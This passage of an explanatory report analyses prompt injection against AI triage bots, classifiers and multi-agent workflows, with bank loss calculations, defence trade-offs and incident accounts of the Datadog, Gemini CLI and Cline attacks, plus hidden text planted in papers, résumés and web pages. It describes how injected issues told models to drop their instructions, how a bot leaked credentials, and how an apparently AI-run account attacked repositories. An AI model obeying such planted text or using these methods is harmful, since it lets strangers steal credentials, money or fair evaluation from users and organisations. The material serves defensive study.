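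The limit applies to one answer, but a session may contain several. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that has committed to using only its commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. When a session allows several answers, the developer has to work out how much harm the worst sequence could do.

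Sometimes the decision itself does the harm. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a paper under review contains praise for itself, and the reviewing assistant gives it too high a score without making any unauthorised tool call. Restricting the assistant's tools wouldn't prevent this. A classifier that accepts or rejects job applicants has the same problem.

### Lowering the limit

A developer can lower the maximum harm a wrong label can do by removing actions, making them less harmful, or requiring a check before they run. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces this kind of damage to systems that have more functions or permissions than they need, or too much freedom to act without approval.

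OWASP's example of excessive permissions is a component that only needs to read data but uses a database account that can also change and delete records. OWASP advises carrying out each action with the specific user's rights and having the downstream system check whether the action is allowed. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model like any other user by validating its answers before they reach other programs. For the bank, the code behind "balance" should only be able to read one customer's accounts.

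A spending cap reduces the loss from a wrong refund. Making other actions reversible reduces the damage that remains after the bank corrects a mistake. If the bank waits two weeks before closing an account and tells the customer immediately, a wrong "account closure" label may take only a phone call to fix. But a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

In May 2026, security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI agents. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first of its kind from those countries. The agencies advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, in a passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

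Requiring confirmation for an action removes it from the set *A*, because the code no longer carries it out unchecked. OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions, but it isn't always obvious which actions are high-impact. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an email assistant that asks for confirmation only when a message leaves the organisation. That would stop the assistant from leaking data to outsiders, but an attacker could still make it ask a coworker to approve something dangerous.

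OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for language model applications moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Improper output handling came last, SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. Restricting a model to a fixed list of labels removes much of the danger of improper output handling, but it does less to limit excessive agency, which depends on which actions the developer attaches to each label.

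### The bank's losses in numbers

The message volumes and amounts in this example are invented, but the two hijack rates are similar in size to those in the experiments. Wu and Lim's attack reached 3.5% after a search, and 50% lies between the results for comments that add no facts and the results for background details.

Suppose the bank receives 100 hostile messages a month, each seeking a refund that it doesn't owe. The code pays automatically whenever the model returns "refund", up to a cap, and every successful attacker claims the full amount. The expected monthly loss is then

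number of hostile messages × hijack rate × cap

| Cap on automatic refunds | Loss at a 3.5% hijack rate | Loss at 50% | Loss at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pounds | 175 pounds | 2,500 pounds | 5,000 pounds |
| 2,000 pounds | 7,000 pounds | 100,000 pounds | 200,000 pounds |

Lowering the cap from 2,000 pounds to 50 pounds cuts the loss by a factor of 40, while lowering the hijack rate from 50% to 3.5% cuts it by a factor of about 14. With the low cap, the bank loses 5,000 pounds a month even if every hostile message hijacks its model. That is less than the 7,000 pounds it would lose with the high cap and a 3.5% hijack rate.

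If the cap applies to each refund separately, however, an attacker can still get 2,000 pounds by making 40 successful claims for 50 pounds each. The bank should therefore also cap each customer's monthly total. The most it can lose in a month is then that total multiplied by the number of accounts the attackers control, however many messages they send.

The low cap also adds staff costs. If 1,000 honest customers a month claim more than 50 pounds, and each claim takes 5 pounds' worth of staff time to check, the cap costs 5,000 pounds a month. At a hijack rate of *h*, it prevents a loss of 100 × *h* × 1,950 pounds, so it pays for itself only if *h* is above about 2.6%. The hijack rate therefore still helps the bank decide how much inconvenience to accept.

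### When a flip gains nothing

A writer gains nothing by flipping a label if they could have got the same result by asking, as with the customer who closes her own account. The table applies this reasoning to other cases, including two labels the bank might add later.

| What the flip does | Who wrote the text | Could the writer get this by asking? | What the writer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the address form | The customer | Yes | Nothing |
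| Waives a fee because of hardship | The customer | Only if she qualifies | The fee |
| Marks her message as urgent | The customer | Only if it is urgent | Faster help, while others wait longer |
| Closes the account | A stranger, in a payment reference | No | Harm to the customer |
| Sends a refund to a new account | A stranger, in an invoice | No | The whole refund |

The hardship label is worth attacking because it automatically waives the fee. The bank could instead use the label to start an application and check the customer's income from its own records. A customer who tricked the model into assigning the label would then get only an application form.

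Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a booking assistant whose user asks for a restaurant table and for the allergies of previous customers. If the assistant can access only the data that user is allowed to access, the request for allergies fails. But a hotel's description could still lead the assistant to book an expensive suite instead of a simple room, because the user is allowed to book either.

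David C repeats a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to move money out of a customer's account, so a model that has read the stranger's invoice shouldn't be able to either. If the bank applied this rule literally, its assistant could never pay a bill after reading one. The customer has to authorize the payment separately, for instance by confirming the payee and amount.

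### What free-text agents concede

Customers seeking refunds or discounts have a clear reason to manipulate a support system. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested how often agents that write their own replies comply with such attempts. The benchmark has 100 hostile messages across ten kinds of customer service, all requesting concessions that the company's rules don't allow. Five models each wrote one reply to every message. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored each reply from 0 to 5 for compliance with the attacker, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

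| Service | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Airline support | About 56% |
| Hotel front desk | About 28% |
| Bank, car dealer and shopping hotline | About 13% to 17% |
| Housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace | About 2% to 6% |

After adjusting for the service and the judge, Zhang estimated that the five models' rates ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

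The agents had no tools and the test ended after their first reply, so a success means the agent wrote something it shouldn't have, not that anyone received money. The ranking of services is also rough because each had only about ten messages.

Persuasion might lead a bank's free-text agent to promise a refund in writing, and a cap on payments doesn't stop the agent from promising more than the cap. A classifier-only design rules out written promises. The same persuasion might still produce the label "refund", but the bank can cap that refund in code.

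### Averages and repeated attempts

The loss calculation for the bank used the same chance of success for every hostile message. Zhang's results show that the rate for a particular service can be far from the average. Averages are even more misleading when an attacker can try again.

If each attempt had an independent 3.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

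1 − (1 − 0.035)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 3.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 51% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. If instead 3.5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate is the same, but someone who repeats a single randomly chosen request still has only a 3.5% chance after 100 attempts.

The experiments suggest that real systems are closer to the second case, since most of Wu and Lim's successful attacks had the same goal and nearly all of Wang and colleagues' successful inputs worked every time they were resent.

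If the chance *p* that an attack succeeds varies between requests, treating repeats as independent overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps sending the same request. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, rises more and more slowly as *p* increases, so its average can't exceed the value calculated from the average *p*.

The same average can greatly understate the danger from an attacker who tries different requests until one works. The attacker can then reuse that request and share it with others. The bank's hijack rate could jump from 3.5% to nearly 100% mid-month, and with a cap of 2,000 pounds, the loss could approach 200,000 pounds. Knowing which requests hijack the model in testing is more useful to the bank than knowing only how many do.

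David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because attackers probably need to refine their attacks and the failures may reveal an attack early. A classifier-only system produces fewer such warnings, since a failed hijack usually ends in an ordinary label such as "balance". The bank could still look for customers whose refund claims keep failing its ledger check. OWASP recommends limiting how many actions the system can take in a given period, which gives staff more time to notice an attack before losses grow.

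### Errors that permit and errors that refuse

A wrong label can make the system do something it should have refused (a permitting error) or stop it from doing something it should have done (a refusing error). Suppose a customer reports a stolen card, and the label flips from "hand to a person" to "balance". The code then shows her account balance instead of transferring her to a person, and the thief can keep using the card.

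The bank's cap on refunds doesn't limit this loss, because the damage happens outside the assistant. A developer working out the worst possible action in a session has to count doing nothing as an action, and estimate the harm that could occur in the meantime.

Some attackers want this kind of error. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list hiding information as one goal of an attacker who targets an email assistant, for example by moving an urgent message to a folder the user rarely opens. An assistant that can only sort mail could still do this by assigning a valid label.

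Permissions, caps and confirmations mainly protect against wrongly allowed requests. To protect against wrongly refused requests, the bank needs another way for customers to get help, such as a button that freezes a card without involving the model.

Stricter checks also tend to cause wrongful refusals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a system that accepts only requests resembling an approved list will block honest requests that the developers didn't think of. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much money is at stake.

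Suppose the bank also receives 10,000 honest messages a month and adds a confidence gate that holds 4% of them for staff to check, about the share held in Yao and colleagues' news test. At 5 pounds of staff time per held message, the gate costs 2,000 pounds a month. With the 50-pound cap and a 50% hijack rate, attackers take 2,500 pounds a month, so the gate would have to stop 80% of hijacks to break even, and Yao and colleagues' gate missed at least half. With the 2,000-pound cap, the gate would only have to stop 2%.

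### How one false rating spreads

Many systems pass one model's answer to other models, which may then rely on it. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, studied this in a simulated finance workflow. A router passes each request to some of seven specialist agents, covering policy, customer service, risk, compliance, fraud, financial analysis and portfolios. Transfers must go through the policy, risk, fraud and compliance agents. A decision gate then rejects the transfer if any of them has raised a concern. (The paper describes the gate as deterministic, but also lists gpt-4o-mini as the model that runs it.)

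Rahman and colleagues ran each request twice from the same database state, once normally and once with errors planted in the workflow. They used fixed rules and two AI judges to score how much each agent's output changed. Local harm is the total change in the agents they targeted, and global harm is the total change in all agents that took part. Dividing one by the other gives

harm amplification = global harm / local harm

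There were twelve scenarios with 100 requests each, and half of the requests contained the trigger for the attack. The impact score in the last column runs from 0 to 1 and measures how badly the whole run went, including wrong accounts and faulty decisions. These are the averages without any defence:

| Where the errors entered | Attacks that got through | Harm amplification | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
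| One specialist | 58.0% | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Several specialists working together | 68.7% | 1.47 | 0.30 |
| Context that the agents share | 70.7% | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Delayed or stored in memory | 60.4% | 1.49 | 0.49 |

Of the three single-specialist scenarios, the attack that lowered the risk agent's rating did the most damage. It succeeded 88% of the time, with an amplification of 4.62. An attack that made the customer-service agent redirect transfers to another account succeeded 42% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to other agents using the risk rating as evidence for their own decisions.

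The researchers planted the false rating themselves, so the 88% measures how often the rest of the workflow completed the task without stopping the error. It doesn't measure an attacker's chance of fooling the risk agent.

When an attack targets only one agent, the amplification ratio counts all the others towards the spread, so it would be higher than in an attack on several agents even if every agent changed equally. In the risk-rating scenario, local harm was 0.24 and global harm was 1.09, which leaves 0.85 for the other agents. If four or five others took part, each changed by about 0.17 to 0.21 on average, slightly less than the risk agent. The error spread widely but didn't grow at each step. Some of the measured change may be ordinary variation, because the score includes differences in wording between the two runs.

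The risk-rating result matters for the bank's limit on losses. Suppose the bank adds a model that labels each refund as low or high risk, and the code sends only high-risk refunds to staff. An attacker who can get a refund labeled low risk can avoid the staff review, so the bank has to calculate its worst loss as if that review didn't exist.

Rahman and colleagues also tested four defences, and the results show a trade-off between wrongly permitting requests and wrongly refusing them. The figures below are averages for attacks on one specialist.

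| Defence | Attacks that got through | Honest requests wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 0% |
| A prompt that repeats the task | 56.7% | 0% |
| ToolSafe, which checks each tool call | 46.7% | 7.3% |
| LlamaFirewall, which looks for injections | 32.7% | 30.0% |
| IntegrityGuard, which compares each agent's answer with its task and tool results | 25.3% | 32.7% |

IntegrityGuard, the researchers' own defence, let the fewest attacks through but also stopped almost a third of honest requests. It did worst on the false risk rating, where it let through 25 of the 50 attacks and stopped 22 of the 50 honest requests.

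## Reports from deployed systems

Incident reports can show that people attack systems like these and what happened afterwards, but not how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Attacks that only change a label are especially easy to miss. A company that finds someone else's software in its product will investigate and perhaps publish what it learns, but if its model sends a ticket to the wrong team, it will probably just move the ticket. Published incidents therefore overrepresent attacks on models with dangerous tools relative to attacks that only change a label.

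### The attempt on Datadog

Datadog, the security company whose researchers steered Jev with a fake policy, develops much of its software in public on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone can report a bug by opening an "issue", or propose a change to the code by opening a "pull request". Either can start an automated job called a workflow. One of Datadog's workflows uses Anthropic's model Claude to decide which team should handle each new issue, so it is a router that takes input from strangers.

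On 27 February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw opened two issues aimed at this workflow, about 14 minutes apart. The account claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog's account of the incident by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that hackerbot-claw used both issues to order the model to drop its instructions. In one, it then told the model to label every open issue, and in the other, to edit the file that lists who is responsible for which code.

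Both issues also told the model to return a team, a Slack channel, a confidence level and an explanation. These are probably the workflow's real output fields, since the attacker knew some of its defensive instructions.

Claude refused both times. It identified each issue as a manipulation attempt, and in one case said it would continue with normal triage.

According to Hamsen and colleagues, an attacker who had taken over the triage workflow's model and run their own code still couldn't have reached sensitive secrets, created a pull request or inserted code into the repository. That leaves smaller harms, such as a misdirected issue or a misleading message to staff. Hamsen and colleagues don't list the workflow's permissions.

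Checking the model's answer against a list of teams would have stopped only one of the two answers the attacker requested. In one issue, the attacker asked for a nonexistent team named after themselves. In the other, they asked for what looks like a real Datadog team, with high confidence, so the answer would have passed both the list check and a minimum for the model's stated confidence. The attacker also expected the model's free-text explanation to appear in Slack, so a successful hijack could have shown staff the attacker's words in a message from their own company's bot.

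Two refusals are weak evidence that the model would keep refusing. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model.

#### A successful attack the same morning

Two hours earlier, the same account had succeeded against another Datadog repository without having to fool a model. A workflow there copied the names of changed files into a script of shell commands, and the attacker had put a command in a file name. The first attempt failed, but the second let the attacker add a harmless change on a new branch of the code.

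The harm came from an untrusted value reaching a program that could run it, as in SQL injection. The extent of the harm depended on the workflow's permissions. The workflow could write to the repository, but company-wide rules stopped it from changing the main branch or the release tags, and from creating or approving pull requests. Datadog found no critical secrets at risk and fixed the workflow that afternoon.

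Datadog has a separate system of language models that labels each pull request benign or malicious. It correctly flagged both of the attacker's pull requests as malicious but didn't prevent the attack. The first alert arrived 33 seconds after the attacker opened the first pull request and 16 seconds after the command had run. The system only alerted staff, so the vulnerable workflow ran again when the second pull request arrived 18 minutes later.

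The account did more damage elsewhere. It ran its own code on several targets and stole credentials that could be used to change a project's code, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026).

### Triage bots with wider powers

#### Gemini CLI

Google's triage bot for Gemini CLI, an AI assistant for the command line, had only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing or commenting on an issue. It also had access to a key for the Gemini model, a token for Google's cloud services and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests.

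Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how the security company Aikido tested this set-up in 2025, using a private copy of the project and test credentials. A planted issue led the model to edit the credentials into the issue's text, where anyone could have read them on the public project. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report, and Aikido never obtained any real Google credentials.

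The model took only declared actions in this test, because editing an issue was on its list. The leak happened because the bot could write free text in the issue and had access to secrets, which a bot for sorting bug reports doesn't need. Removing either ability would have stopped the leak. If the bot could only have chosen among labels that Google's staff had written, it couldn't have written a credential in the issue.

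#### Cline

At Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant, someone obtained real credentials and used them. Cline added a Claude triage bot to its GitHub project on 21 December 2025. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the bot by opening an issue, and the model could run any shell command.

The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). But it also shared temporary storage with a nightly workflow that published a test version of the product and held the credentials for doing so. An attacker who controlled the triage bot could leave altered files in the shared storage for the nightly workflow to load.

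The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this flaw and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection*, Khan lists four further attempts to get an answer before he published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. It also tried to revoke its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript software.

On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package was unchanged, but whoever held the token could have published something much worse.

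The attacker probably got in through the triage bot. Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly workflow's records from 31 January to 3 February, but said the entry point was unclear. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the theft to an issue opened on 28 January, whose author had apparently copied a test that Khan had left in a public repository. *Incident 1680*, in the AI Incident Database, states only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the bot.

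If Bargury is right, the harm came from excess permission, not from a label or extracted value. Had the bot only been able to return a label, the issue would at worst have ended up in the wrong queue. The worst action in a session also looks harder to work out here than it did for the bank, because the dangerous route ran through storage that wasn't listed in the workflow's permissions. GitHub has since closed that route. Its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that workflows that outsiders can trigger may no longer write to the storage they share with a project's trusted workflows.

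Cline was warned a week before the unauthorised release. On 10 February, someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to hold working publishing credentials for Cline, and Khan passed this on. The next day Cline told him that it had revoked every publishing token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit was correct at the time, but the stolen npm token still worked, and Cline discovered its mistake only after someone had used the token.

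#### A narrower version

Hamsen and colleagues publish a sample workflow that comes close to a classifier-only design. It labels pull requests by their titles:

1. Ordinary code saves the title to a file.
2. Claude may read that file and edit one other, in which it writes "new-feature", "bug-fix" or "documentation".
3. Code stops the job if the answer is anything else.
4. A separate step applies the label. Only this step receives the GitHub token.

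An attacker who hijacks the model can get a bug fix labelled as documentation, but should be able to do little else. The workflow uses the same Claude component as Datadog's and Cline's triage bots, so these cases differ mainly in how developers configured it. More than 10,000 public workflows use that component.

### Hidden text for automated reviewers and recruiters

When a model only scores or sorts documents, the people who write them may try to raise their own scores. One way is to hide text that software extracts but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page. Three studies counted such attempts in research papers (Lin, 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*), in job applications (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*), and on the web (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang,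 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*).

| Material | How the researchers searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers posted before publication | Web searches for known phrases | 18 papers |
| 196,682 résumés | A detector for hidden text | 2,030 flagged résumés |
| Web pages at 1.2 billion addresses, plus results from two other search services | 3,963 known phrases | 502 demands for positive reviews, 1,040 promotions of content or products, 48 promotions of job candidates |

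None of the three studies established that hidden text changed a real decision.

#### Research papers

All 18 papers were on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, and all contained instructions for AI reviewers to be favourable. Three also listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin treats 18 as a minimum, because authors could include such instructions in the version they send to a conference and remove them before posting the paper publicly.

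Some authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers. Others said they were trying to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin finds this excuse hard to accept because a neutral request could also catch those reviewers, and these texts were all requests for praise.

The evidence that hidden instructions can sway AI reviewers comes from laboratory tests. Lin cites a study in which injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own test, hidden text had no effect when he had asked the model for a negative review. He also cites a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions, but this seems to measure how often a model adds a citation, not how often it raises a score. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, gives the same figure for markers that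 a conference can hide in papers to detect reviewers who use AI. The markers make a model include a particular citation in its review. A model can add a citation without changing its opinion of the paper, so the 98.6% figure is poor evidence about scores.

The markers provide some evidence from real use. ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, put them in submissions, checked the results by hand and sanctioned reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. Hidden text therefore reached the models that some reviewers were using and changed what those models wrote. Wang, Li and colleagues found only limited evidence that manipulation has changed a conference's official decisions.

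If hidden text does raise a paper's score, the harm comes from the label itself, so a conference can limit that harm by giving the label less influence. AAAI, another large AI conference, began attaching an AI-written review to every paper with its 2026 edition, but these reviews contain no scores and people still make the decisions. Searching for hidden text would only partly help, because in laboratory tests, rewording a paper's visible text without changing its evidence has also raised AI reviewers' scores.

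#### Job applications

The résumés came from hireEZ, a company that makes recruitment software. More than 90% of the flagged ones contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no instruction to the model. Most of these applicants were supplying values for the software to extract.

The practice is older than screening by language models. In the collection that goes back furthest, the detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés from 2019 to 2023. Applicants in the early years were presumably trying to fool simpler keyword searches. The flagged share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

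General detectors of prompt injection were of little use. On a test set with 100 confirmed cases, one detector found 7 and another found 5. A third found 87, but over 99% of its alarms were false. Once software has extracted the text, hidden skills look like any other skills. Similarly, an injection filter found nothing to flag in the false data in Choi and colleagues' tests. The detector that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built for hireEZ instead checks the page for text that is too small or too faint for a person to read, so it can't catch false claims in normal type.

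Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call their overall figure of about 1% a conservative lower bound, but it could be too high or too low. Their manual checks suggest that 14% of the detector's 2,030 flags, or about 280, are false alarms. They inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The researchers had no record of who got an interview and chose not to test the attacks on a live system, so the study doesn't show whether any applicant gained from the hidden text. If some did, the cause was usually a false extracted value.

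#### Web pages

Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 hidden or visible instructions to AI systems, of which about a tenth tried to improve somebody's reputation. Many of the rest tried to keep AI systems from reusing a site's content, or to make them produce nonsense. Almost all the instructions they found told the model to abandon its task, partly because the researchers searched for phrases typical of such commands. They would have missed a page that hid false product details or a list of keywords, which was the usual approach in the résumés.

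They also tested 100 of these texts on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page. Small models given the page as plain text followed the planted instructions most often, but only 8% of the time. Commercial models whose weights are not public did so in 0.6% of all runs. In six runs, a model's output mentioned the planted instruction, but the model still followed it. The texts had various aims, and the models were writing summaries, not scores, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a planted demand for a good review would succeed.

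Across all models, the rate of obeying hidden text was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML, the code behind the page, which can show that a passage is hidden. Long HTML pages also caused more errors, so some of the models that didn't obey had failed to answer at all. Many applications strip a document down to plain text before asking a model for a label, which saves money but removes the signs that part of the text was hidden.
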